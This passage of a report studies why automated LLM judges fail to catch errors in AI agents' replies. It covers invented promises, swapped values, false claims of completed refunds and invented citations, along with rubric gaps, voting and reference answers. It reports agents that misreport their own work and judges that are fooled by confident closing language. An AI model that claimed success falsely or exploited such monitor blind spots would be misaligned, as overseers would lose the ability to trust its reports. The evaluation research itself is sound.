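The two roles differ in both the material and the task that the judge receives. To separate these factors, Mohammadi published predictions for the main comparisons, then ran all four combinations of material and task in one session. This time every faulty run had a matching clean version, which brought the number of clean runs to 141.

| Judge sees | Judge's task | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, early stop | Δ, invented promise |
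|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | +0.78 | +0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | +0.80 | +0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.18 |

Distraction by the steps can explain only a small part of this model's failure. When the judge was told to judge only the reply, it caught 13 of 50 invented promises instead of 9, a difference small enough to be chance. If distraction were the only cause, that instruction should have solved the problem.

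The model may also be too weak to notice that a statement has no support, or the prompts may not have been direct enough about comparing the reply with the tool outputs. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The prompt for judging the reply told the judge to check whether it resolved the wrong thing, left the request unresolved, contradicted itself or promised something the request could not support. No prompt told the judge to list the reply's statements and look for each one in the tool outputs, and Mohammadi did not test a separate check of that kind.

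Seeing the steps made the judge more willing to pass replies in general. In the original runs, the reply-only judge flagged 50% of the replies with an invented promise and 34% of the same replies without it. When the judge was shown the steps and told to check them, the rates fell to 18% and 0%. Both rates fell by about the same amount, so the judge did not get much better at distinguishing replies with an invented promise from those without one.

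Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar shift in judges that read images. They showed 14 models an image, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones. When a plausible explanation accompanied the answer, they rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of correct ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change.

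An explanation borrowed from a different question made the judges more likely to reject an answer, so the extra text has to seem to support the answer to produce the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. A trajectory, unlike an explanation, contains real evidence. Still, six correct steps could reassure a judge about a reply in much the same way, even when one sentence of that reply has nothing to do with them.

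### Majority voting

A common way to make a judge more reliable is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Mohammadi ran the step-checking judge three times on each trajectory, with some randomness in its output, and counted the trajectory as faulty if at least two of the verdicts said so. This took about 30 seconds per trajectory instead of 10 and caught 8 of the 50 invented promises, one fewer than a single pass.

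Voting helps when each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong and the errors vary from one attempt to the next. Neither condition held here. On 32 of the 42 misses, none of the three verdicts flagged the run, and on the other 10 only one did. If each verdict had an independent 18% chance of catching a promise, a majority would still catch only about 9%.

Flagging a run if any of the three verdicts flagged it would have caught only 18 of the invented promises, or 36%. It would also have raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% of clean runs. That increase matters because clean runs usually far outnumber faulty ones. If 5% of runs had a fault, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 82% to 70%.

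### How far the support-desk result reaches

All these figures come from one simulated desk. The result for invented promises comes from one small local model and four sentences, and the 50 runs repeat the same wording, so they are not independent tests. A frontier model might do much better. The experiment shows that a judge can check steps perfectly and still miss most false statements in the reply, but it does not show how often that happens elsewhere.

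Mohammadi also let the 14B model act as the agent in 60 cases. A rule-based program, which could not detect invented promises, found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the seven runs it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as though it had resolved the request. The planted stops were easier to catch because their replies said that the agent was still looking into the matter.

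Larger tests have found that this sort of reply misleads other judges too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the agent claimed to have completed an action that never happened. One agent told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of it.

Advani gave five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mixture of such false claims and genuine successes. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. When the judges were told to go through the conversation turn by turn, their AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.59. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65.

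According to Advani, judges take confident closing language as evidence of success. Three of the judges rated runs that ended with a claim of success as considerably more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. Removing the closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges, but the best still reached only 0.64. The support-desk results fit this explanation, since most of the invented promises also sound like confident reports of completed work. But Advani's judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, and a judge could get that right and still miss a wrong detail in the reply.

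These results suggest that a step-checking judge would probably pass the reply in the firmware example. The invented record CFG-2207 is the closer match to Mohammadi's promises, because neither has a source.

The judge does have a correct value to compare with the swapped offset, but the two look almost the same. Mohammadi planted no miscopied values, so the experiment can't show whether judges catch them more or less often than invented statements.

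### A rubric with no place for the error

The support-desk judge had a rule against unsupported statements, but a rubric for grading trajectories may have no such rule. The documentation for Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator*, a ready-made judge in a toolkit for building agents, includes a sample rubric that awards 1.0 if the agent searches a database and then formats the results, 0.5 if it uses those tools in the wrong order, and 0 if it misses a step. Like Microsoft, Strands uses a separate evaluator to grade the reply.

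The documentation also recommends keeping the trajectory short, for example by passing only the tool names, so that the judge can read all of a long run. A judge given only the tool names could not find the wrong offset under any rubric, because it would not see the search result.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *The Coverage Selection Gap* that "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) show this problem in practice in *Catching One in Five*, a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions in English and Mandarin, and asks for confirmation before placing an order. A test program generated varied conversations with it, typically with five to nine customer messages each.

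A built-in judge passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization. It gave a reason for each grade and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. The gate, a separate piece of software, failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or failed a hard-coded test, so a conversation could fail all three of the judge's criteria and still pass the gate.

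People read the transcripts and tool calls in full to find out what the automated review missed, and recorded a pattern only if the same problem recurred in several conversations. In one batch they found nine patterns, of which the automated system had captured two, or 22%. With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, none of which the gate had failed, they confirmed 23 distinct defects. The paper's title comes from a rough running estimate, pooled over several batches, that the system captures about 18% of patterns.

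Zhang and colleagues attribute the two captures to the gate, but they may have come from the judge's log of low scores instead. The conversations in the smaller batch are numbered 166 to 196. These numbers fall within the larger batch's range of 166 to 265, and the gate failed none of the conversations in that range.

### Notes that never reached the gate

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, but none of them caused the gate to fail a conversation. A keyword search classified 114 of the notes as problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice, apparently because that was the loosest of its three criteria.

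In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would have checked the cart for dairy before confirming. The judge had no criterion for safety, so it classified this kind of case under brand voice too.

In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, always because the agent had returned nothing and never for poor quality. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note. A 0% failure rate from such a gate can't be used to estimate how many conversations went wrong, even if the figure is later corrected.

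The rubric and the gate caused separate failures. With better criteria, the judge could have recorded the defects correctly, but the gate still wouldn't have used its scores. If the gate had used the scores, it could have blocked the orders, but engineers would have seen a brand-voice problem and might have adjusted the agent's tone.

### Which of the missed defects were factual

Most of the missed defects were not false statements. Across all the batches, the human reviewers confirmed 30 patterns:

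| Kind of defect | Patterns | Matching criterion in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or earlier messages | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Breaking limits, such as the confirmation step | 3 | None |
| Failing to recover, for example after an abandoned request for a human | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

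Half of the patterns belong to categories with no criterion. The largest of these categories concerns state, meaning what is in the cart and what the customer and agent have agreed so far. To find a defect in state, a judge has to compare messages from different points in the conversation. A false number in a reply is a different problem, so the overall capture rate is weak evidence of how well a judge catches factual errors.

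Two of the patterns involve false figures. In one, the agent invented statistics, such as a claim that something applied to "~17% of orders". Zhang and colleagues describe the judge's detection rate for these as medium, and point out that a simple text search for the tilde before the number could find them too. In the other pattern, the agent quoted the wrong price or total, and the judge's detection rate was low. The wrong figure appears in a single message, but the judge could recognise it as wrong only by comparing it with the cart that the tools returned, which it did not do.

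The same comparison would expose the wrong offset in the firmware example. The invented statistic looks suspicious on its own, but a wrong price looks no different from a correct one.

The judge's notes suggest that misfiling does not explain the missed prices. Only 2 of the 125 notes concerned knowledge or tools, even though that category contains 8 of the 30 patterns. These figures don't give a detection rate, because the notes and patterns come from partly different conversations and count different things. But they are consistent with the judge noticing many problems with the state of an order and misfiling them, while seldom noticing wrong facts.

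Zhang and colleagues propose adding criteria for state, limits, recovery and safety, letting a reply fail the gate on these criteria, and showing the judge how the cart changes between messages. They have not tested these changes, but they predict that new criteria alone would improve the labels and catch few additional defects that span several messages. None of the four criteria covers factual accuracy, so a wrong price would still have no clear place in the rubric.

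The study covers one agent and one brand, and the figure of 0 out of 23 rests on a single analyst's reading. The test program also favoured complicated orders, which produce many of the defects that the gate is worst at catching, so ordinary customers would probably cause fewer of these defects. The researchers confirmed in the code that the scores are not connected to the gate, so that finding does not depend on the sample.

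### Whether a rubric narrows what a judge notices

The coffee agent's judge wrote notes about problems outside its criteria, but a rubric may still make a judge more likely to overlook such problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call this tendency criteria loophole bias. They had a language model alter answers to exploit gaps in a rubric and measured how often a judge's score rose by more than a set amount.

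On creative writing, the share of inflated scores was 8 to 12 percentage points above the baseline for each of five judges. On role-playing, where the rubric deducted points for specific faults, the share barely changed for three ordinary models but roughly doubled for two models trained to reason at length. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, claims more generally that rubrics "license" judges "to ignore everything else". The measurements support a weaker claim, that some judges overlook more when they follow a loosely written rubric.

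Li and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a judge gives similar scores on different criteria even when the work is clearly weaker on one of them. If a team adds an accuracy item to a procedural rubric, a judge that has just passed a run on five procedural items may be inclined to pass it on accuracy too. Grading each criterion separately reduced the effect but took more work, and in a related test the judges then reported one or two faults in answers that had none.

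A rubric can also include the facts themselves. Karkehabadi and colleagues used legal review tasks, each with 58 to 73 criteria written by experts. One criterion requires the summary to state a total contract value of $43.2 million. A judge with that criterion doesn't have to decide which figure to check.

Writing so many criteria by hand is expensive, and the automatic method that the researchers tested often ranked the right ones too low. On four tasks, its full pool of candidates covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but its 60 highest-ranked candidates covered only 34.9%. A language model matched the candidates to the experts' criteria, and no human checked the matches. Criteria ranked higher if they resembled many others in the pool, so a rare but important requirement, such as a check on one particular number, could end up near the bottom.

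The five-item rubric in the firmware example has the same gap as the coffee agent's rubric. Even if the judge notices the swapped digits, the closest item covers whether the assistant searched the file, and the correct score is still a pass. The judge might mention the discrepancy in its explanation, but a gate that uses only the scores would release the reply.

A sixth item, for whether every value in the reply matches its source, would let the judge record the error. The gate would also have to reject any reply that failed this item. If it averaged the scores instead, a reply that passed the other five items would score 83%, which many thresholds would accept. The item would help only if the judge actually compared the values with the source. The support-desk judge had a similar rule and still passed 41 of 50 invented promises.

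## How often judges find false statements when asked to look for them

The judge that missed most of the invented promises at the support desk was a small model, and none of its prompts told it to check each statement against the tool outputs. A stronger judge with instructions to assess facts might do better. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 tried this with frontier models. In most of these tests, the judges could not search for evidence and had to rely on the text and what they had learned in training.

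### Planted errors in research reports

A research agent searches the web over many steps and then writes a long report with citations. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, built 472 pairs of such runs. The runs in each pair are identical except for one error, which a language model inserted at a chosen place. Of these errors, 140 are in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report. Two annotators checked that each error was present in the edited version and absent from the original. Any other faults in the original also appear in the edited version.

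Many of the errors are small. In a report on selenium in crops, the editing model changed "selenate" to "selenite", which is a different compound. In another report, it swapped two citation numbers, so each claim pointed to the other's source.

In the main test, a judge scored the two versions separately from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, including factual accuracy. The researchers averaged each version's scores and counted a success only if the original had the higher average.

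| Judge | All 200 report errors | The 83 faithfulness errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 30.1% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to factual errors. It covers 29 fabrications, 26 wrong or unsupported citations and 28 claims that had lost their supporting evidence. The other 117 errors include missing topics, digressions and bad grammar, such as "admit" in place of "admits". Because the column covers only 83 pairs, each figure in it has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

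Equal scores count as misses, so these percentages do not measure recall. A judge may notice a wrong compound and still give both reports a 4 for accuracy. If a judge gives equal scores to 50 pairs out of 100, prefers the original in 37 and prefers the edited version in 13, its accuracy is 37%, although it is right about three times out of four when its scores differ. A judge that gave random scores and never tied would reach 50% without detecting anything. A result of 35% therefore means that a team relying on these scores would see a difference in the right direction about one time in three, not that the judge noticed 35% of the errors or did worse than guessing.

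In tool use, as at the support desk, judges recognised a bad step more reliably than an unsupported statement. When the agent had picked the wrong tool, GPT-5.4 scored the original higher in 10 of 11 pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9 of 11. When the error was a fact that no retrieved source contained, or a citation to a source that did not support the claim, GPT-5.4 scored the original higher in only 20 of 54 pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 28 of 54. Both models are far stronger than the support-desk judge, but they are older than Claude Fable 5.2, and newer models may do better.

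### Grading one passage at a time

One wrong word has little effect on the overall impression of a long report, so Wang and colleagues also had four of the judges grade shorter passages, both with the rubric and with a single overall score.

| Judge | Whole report, rubric | Passage, rubric | Whole report, one score | Passage, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
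| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% | 10.5% | 25.4% |

Shorter passages and the rubric each helped every judge find false statements. Together they raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 12.5% to 56.9%. Asking for a separate score on facts probably makes judges less likely to miss an error because the rest of the passage is well written.

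Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from shorter passages to the altered text becoming directly visible to the judge. A reviewer of a real reply would not have this advantage, because they don't know which passage contains the error. They would have to grade every passage, and the test did not measure how many sound passages would get low scores. Judging the whole text worked better for some faults that only become clear in context, such as drifting off topic.

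Some systems generate several replies and send the user the one that a judge scores highest. To imitate this, the researchers grouped each original with four to seven faulty versions and counted a success only if the judge scored the original above all of them. Accuracy fell, more for trajectories than for final reports. Some of the fall is expected, because a random choice is right half the time with two candidates but only 12.5% to 20% of the time with five to eight. Still, the judge only has to score one faulty version too highly for it to displace the sound one, so generating more candidates doesn't make up for a weak judge.

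### Letting the judge answer "uncertain"

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, asked 14 models whether a text contained a hallucination. This is a more direct way to find out whether a judge has noticed an error than comparing scores. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and after a yes they had to quote the false words and correct them. A right verdict earned one point, a wrong one nothing, and "uncertain" half a point.

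The first part of the test uses passages from Wikipedia and answers to factual questions, some of them with altered details. The published scores and rates of uncertainty are enough to work out how often each judge was right and wrong on the English texts:

| Judge | Score | Right | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 76.6% | 16.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 81.1% | 0.9% | 18.0% |
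| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63.5% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.3% | 37.5% | 55.6% | 6.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini scored almost 20 points apart but gave wrong verdicts equally often. GPT-5-mini lost points mostly by declining to decide. If either model screened texts and sent every uncertain case to a person, few errors would get through, but GPT-5-mini would send more than half of the texts.

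A correct verdict doesn't show that the judge found every error. One altered passage, about the song "There! I've Said It Again", has six alterations, including a different songwriter, an invented magazine citation, and a record's catalogue number changed from Victor 20-1637 to 20-1638. A judge that notices only the songwriter misses the other five and still gets full marks for its verdict.

Qiu and colleagues therefore scored the quoted words separately, using F1, which combines the share of false details that the judge found with the share of details it flagged that were in fact false. This score is more relevant to a user who needs the right part number. On the English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.9%.

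The second part describes people, places and events that do not exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" for over 90% of the English passages. That is reasonable, because a judge without access to records can't distinguish an invented festival from an obscure one. GPT-5-mini called 93% of those passages hallucinated, but this part contains no genuine passages, so a judge that flagged everything would score perfectly.

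A judge that sees only the reply would be in the same position with the invented record CFG-2207 in the firmware example, because nothing in the reply shows whether the record exists. If the judge flags it, the judge may just be flagging unfamiliar identifiers in general, including real ones.

### Judging whole agent runs

The third part of the test consists of agent runs with one altered turn. In one of them, a tool returned an author's ID as 5 and the agent reported it as 8. The judge needs no outside knowledge for this part because the correct value is in the text. Even so, the best score on the English runs was only 72.4%, from GPT-5.4. On the Chinese runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 64.6%, and most models scored close to 50%, about the same as guessing. They almost never answered "uncertain".

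The judges caught most of the errors despite their low scores, which averaged about 59% over the two languages. On average, they flagged 84% of the runs in which the agent had misread or misreported a tool's result, and about 80% of all altered runs. If these recall figures cover both languages and half of the runs were clean, the judges must also have flagged roughly 60% of the clean runs. A judge like that would be of little use for screening replies, because it would block more sound ones than it released.

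Some of the wrong verdicts may come from flaws in the test. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they accepted 92% of the alterations to English runs and 84% of those to Chinese runs.

Alterations made by a language model may also differ from the mistakes agents make on their own. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 693 unaltered runs from seven agent systems, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. Thirteen models judged whether each run contained a hallucination and, if so, which step caused it.

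GPT-5 was best at telling hallucinated runs from sound ones, with 70.6% of its verdicts correct. Calling every run hallucinated would have given 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding the step responsible, which it did in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs. When the cause was a mistake in calling tools, such as a wrong argument or a missing call, the five commercial models found the step only 11.6% of the time on average.

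Liu and colleagues made the set hard on purpose. Before the test, they had four models judge every run and removed the runs on which all four agreed. The same four models were among the thirteen judges tested, so the results understate how well those four would do on an ordinary mixture of runs.

GPT-5 did worse on longer runs, finding the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with at most five steps but 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Showing it the run one step at a time raised its overall rate from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens. This did not improve its verdict on whether anything was wrong.

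Qiu and colleagues used the same 693 runs to check their own test. Models with high recall on the altered runs also tended to have high recall on the natural ones (a correlation of 0.87), but the correlation for overall accuracy was only 0.17. Results on the altered runs are therefore a fair guide to which judges flag many errors, but a poor guide to which judges avoid flagging clean runs.

### Questions that the judge cannot answer

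A judge without a reference answer has to work out the right answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this limits a judge. The researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the cases on which the analysts reached no verdict. Five of the models then judged the same answers, so the researchers could compare how a judge graded answers to a question with whether it had answered that question correctly itself.

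The study measures agreement between judge and analysts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If 50% agreement is expected by chance and the judge agrees with the analysts 80% of the time, κ is 0.6. A κ of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

These are the values for judges that graded one answer at a time:

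| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own answer as reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
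| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Four of the five judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly. The fifth, Yi, graded poorly whether or not its own answer was right. A reference answer written by a human expert removed most of the gap, because the judge then had to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. When grading single answers, even the small Qwen model with expert references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with its own answers (0.63 to 0.52). When the task was to pick the better of two answers, GPT-4o still agreed with them more (0.64 to 0.56).

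The reference has to be correct but doesn't have to be written by a person. Human-checked GPT-4o answers worked about as well as the experts' own. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, a deliberately wrong reference reduced κ to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference.

Reference answers used in practice are also sometimes wrong. MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 of them and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

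The judges in this study date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions about finance and mathematics. But a model cannot learn from general training where a particular firmware file stores its serial number. For such values, even a highly capable judge has no answer of its own and must use the tool output as the reference.

### When the reference contradicts the judge's training

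A judge given a reference answer may not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four public datasets and replaced the reference answers with different ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or someone unconnected with football. The judge then had to say whether a reply was correct according to the reference it was given. This comparison is easy because each reply plainly names either the original answer or the replacement.

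GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. Across all the datasets and both kinds of replacement, its accuracy fell by between 8 and 49 percentage points. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, which counts against Lee and colleagues' conclusion that even strong judges often fail this test. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

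The judges failed most often by rejecting replies that matched the replaced reference. A reviewer of agent replies who made this mistake would wrongly flag a statement that faithfully reports its source. The opposite mistake would be to pass a reply that repeats common knowledge that the user's document contradicts, as in the earlier example of Paris and Cape Town.

The loss seems to come from what the model had learned in training. It almost disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. This suggests that judges should follow tool outputs fairly well when checking record numbers and offsets, because they have learned nothing about them. They are more likely to go wrong on values they have seen many times, such as the usual settings of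 a popular device when the user's own device has different ones.

Better instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. A firmer instruction reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, apparently because it had more opportunity to argue against the reference.

### Confident wording

The judges Advani tested on false claims of success did little better than random guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC counts a tie as half a success instead of a miss, so ties don't explain this result, though they might explain the results for the planted errors in research reports.

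To test whether the judges lacked information, Advani gave three of them the full specification of each task, including requirements the agent had not seen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each scored 0.53. Sonnet had done just as well without the specification when it didn't see the agent's closing message.

By contrast, references helped a lot on finance questions, probably because those references were expert answers, which a judge can compare directly with the reply. A task specification describes what should happen, so the judge still has to check the tool calls to see whether it did.

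The judges preferred confident endings so strongly that they usually rated failed runs that claimed success above those that admitted failure. In Advani's comparison of the two groups, all 25 combinations of judge and prompt had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.30, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Relying on these scores would therefore bring more scrutiny to agents that admit a problem than to agents that hide one.

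The problem remained in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, where the judges saw none of the agent's language, only a list of its calls to other programs. The best AUROC for telling false claims from admitted failures was 0.54. Advani attributes this to the judges taking a long, complicated list as a sign of a finished task. Reminding the judges that an agent can't change anything by only reading data helped GPT-4o but made Sonnet 4.5 worse.

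Advani trained a much simpler program, a classifier, on labelled runs to recognise the words and phrases typical of false claims, and it did better than any of the judges. Its AUROC was 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in its training data. If people reviewed the 10% of runs rated most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false claims using the classifier's ratings and 13% using the best judge's.

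This comparison favours the classifier, since the judges had no training on such cases and were older models, the newest being Sonnet 4.5. Half of the runs the classifier flagged at that level were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was transferred between the airline and shop settings. It has learned only how false claims tend to be worded, so it cannot verify a value and would treat refunds of $686 and $668 the same. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the run directly with the state of the system the agent was supposed to change.

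## What close human reading catches and what it misses

A person can miss a wrong digit as easily as a judge can, especially when reading only to see whether a reply answers the question. Close reading is slower. The reader keeps the run's log open, stops at every name, number and reference in the reply, and does the following for each one:

1. Ask where the value came from.
2. Find that place in the log.
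3. Compare the two values character by character, and check that they describe the same thing.
4. Ask whether the value is plausible, given what else the reader knows.

In the firmware example, the reader finds the field's location, length and format in the manual. The offset 0x1F40 should come from the file search. The log does contain a search result, so the reader notices the error only by comparing the characters and seeing that the search returned 0x1F04. The reader can catch the record CFG-2207 without this comparison, because it doesn't appear in the log.

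Asking whether the values are plausible would probably not have exposed either error. The wrong offset is 8,000 in decimal, which looks at least as natural a starting point for a field as 7,940, and the invented record has a normal format. The plausibility check is meant to catch errors in the source itself. If the manual had misprinted the length as 2 characters and the assistant had copied it, the reply would match its source, and only a reader who knew that serial numbers are longer would notice the error.

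### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The government had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$439,142 for the work. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report in early August. In it he came across a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer, but the book's subject was outside her field.

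*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes Rudge as saying the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025) reports that Rudge knocked on colleagues' doors to ask whether the titles were theirs, then went back to the document and found that three of the references did not exist.

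The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released a journalist's list of the errors under freedom-of-information law. Two of the invented books were cited under Burton Crawford's name with precise page numbers. She confirmed that neither existed, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. Another reference gave the right author, journal and issue for a Terry Carney article but the wrong title. According to the list, Deloitte cited the article to support its design principles for the system, whereas Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Rudge later found an apparently invented quotation from a court decision and reported it to the Australian Financial Review, which published *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025).

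Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It corrected the report, stood by its recommendations and agreed to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.

Rudge doubted the book because he knew the field, and a reader from another field would have had no reason to doubt it. But he could not confirm his doubt from expertise alone, since a colleague may publish something unexpected. He had to trace the reference to its supposed author, and a non-specialist with a library catalogue could have done much the same. The Carney reference was harder to check, because only someone who read the article could tell that it did not support the point.

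Rudge also had no rubric. A reviewer with a form about the report's methods and recommendations could have completed it without looking at a footnote. The people who read the ordering agent's transcripts were similarly free to record problems outside the judge's criteria.

None of these accounts of the Deloitte case mentions an automated judge, so the case can't be used to compare one with a human reader. The case also came to light because one reader caught the errors, and nobody knows how many other specialists read the report and noticed nothing.

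### Errors that people found after a judge's approval

Better evidence comes from studies in which people graded the same answers as a judge without seeing its verdicts. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data-analysis tasks, three annotators reviewed 450 answers, half of which an automated judge had passed. Each annotator saw the question, the correct answer and the agent's answer. They rejected 22 of the 225 answers that the judge had passed, about one in ten, and accepted 9 of the 225 that it had failed. Only one person reviewed each answer, so some of these disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes.

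In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a model split answers about heart conditions into single claims and compared each with passages from the European guidelines. A clinician then read 100 of the claims the model had accepted, without seeing any verdict, and found 5 wrong. Two gave a threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. All five errors slightly changed a limit or a recommendation, and none was a complete invention.

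The researchers had deliberately included claims that a second model disputed, which raised the number of errors in the sample. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

A reader who finds the right number in the log still has to check what it refers to. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' experiment files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in those files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. A check that looked only for the value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

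Two annotators independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Different people therefore seem able to trace numbers with similar results, at least when they have the files and the same instructions.

### Experts and judges on the same reports

People agree much less when they assess a report's overall quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked AI-written reports answering scientific questions, mostly about computer science. Two experts ranked each set of three reports and agreed on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. An automated judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%.

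The experts' figure is low partly because the researchers counted a tie as disagreement if only one expert declared it. Giving half credit for those ties raised agreement to 82.9%. Still, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found similarly low agreement, 58%, among experts who compared pairs of AI-written research reports. If two experts often prefer different reports, a judge's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that the judge has missed an error.

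Hwang and colleagues got more informative results when they asked about citations directly. Experts and the judge assessed the same claims, and they agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether the cited sources were relevant to it. The judge was usually more lenient. The study had no independent answer key, so it can't show how often the experts were right.

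Specialist knowledge also seemed to affect how often experts agreed with the judge. Their ratings of how well citations supported claims matched the judge's in 63.3% of comparisons when the questions were near their field, but in only 53.3% when they had written the questions themselves on topics they knew intimately. The researchers suggest that specialists have firmer expectations of how much support a claim needs. With only 20 questions in one group and 25 in the other, the difference could also be due to chance.

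Judges are sometimes stricter than people. In a sample of 102 claims from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that one annotator had accepted. The researchers think the model applied the rule against overstatement more strictly than the annotator did.

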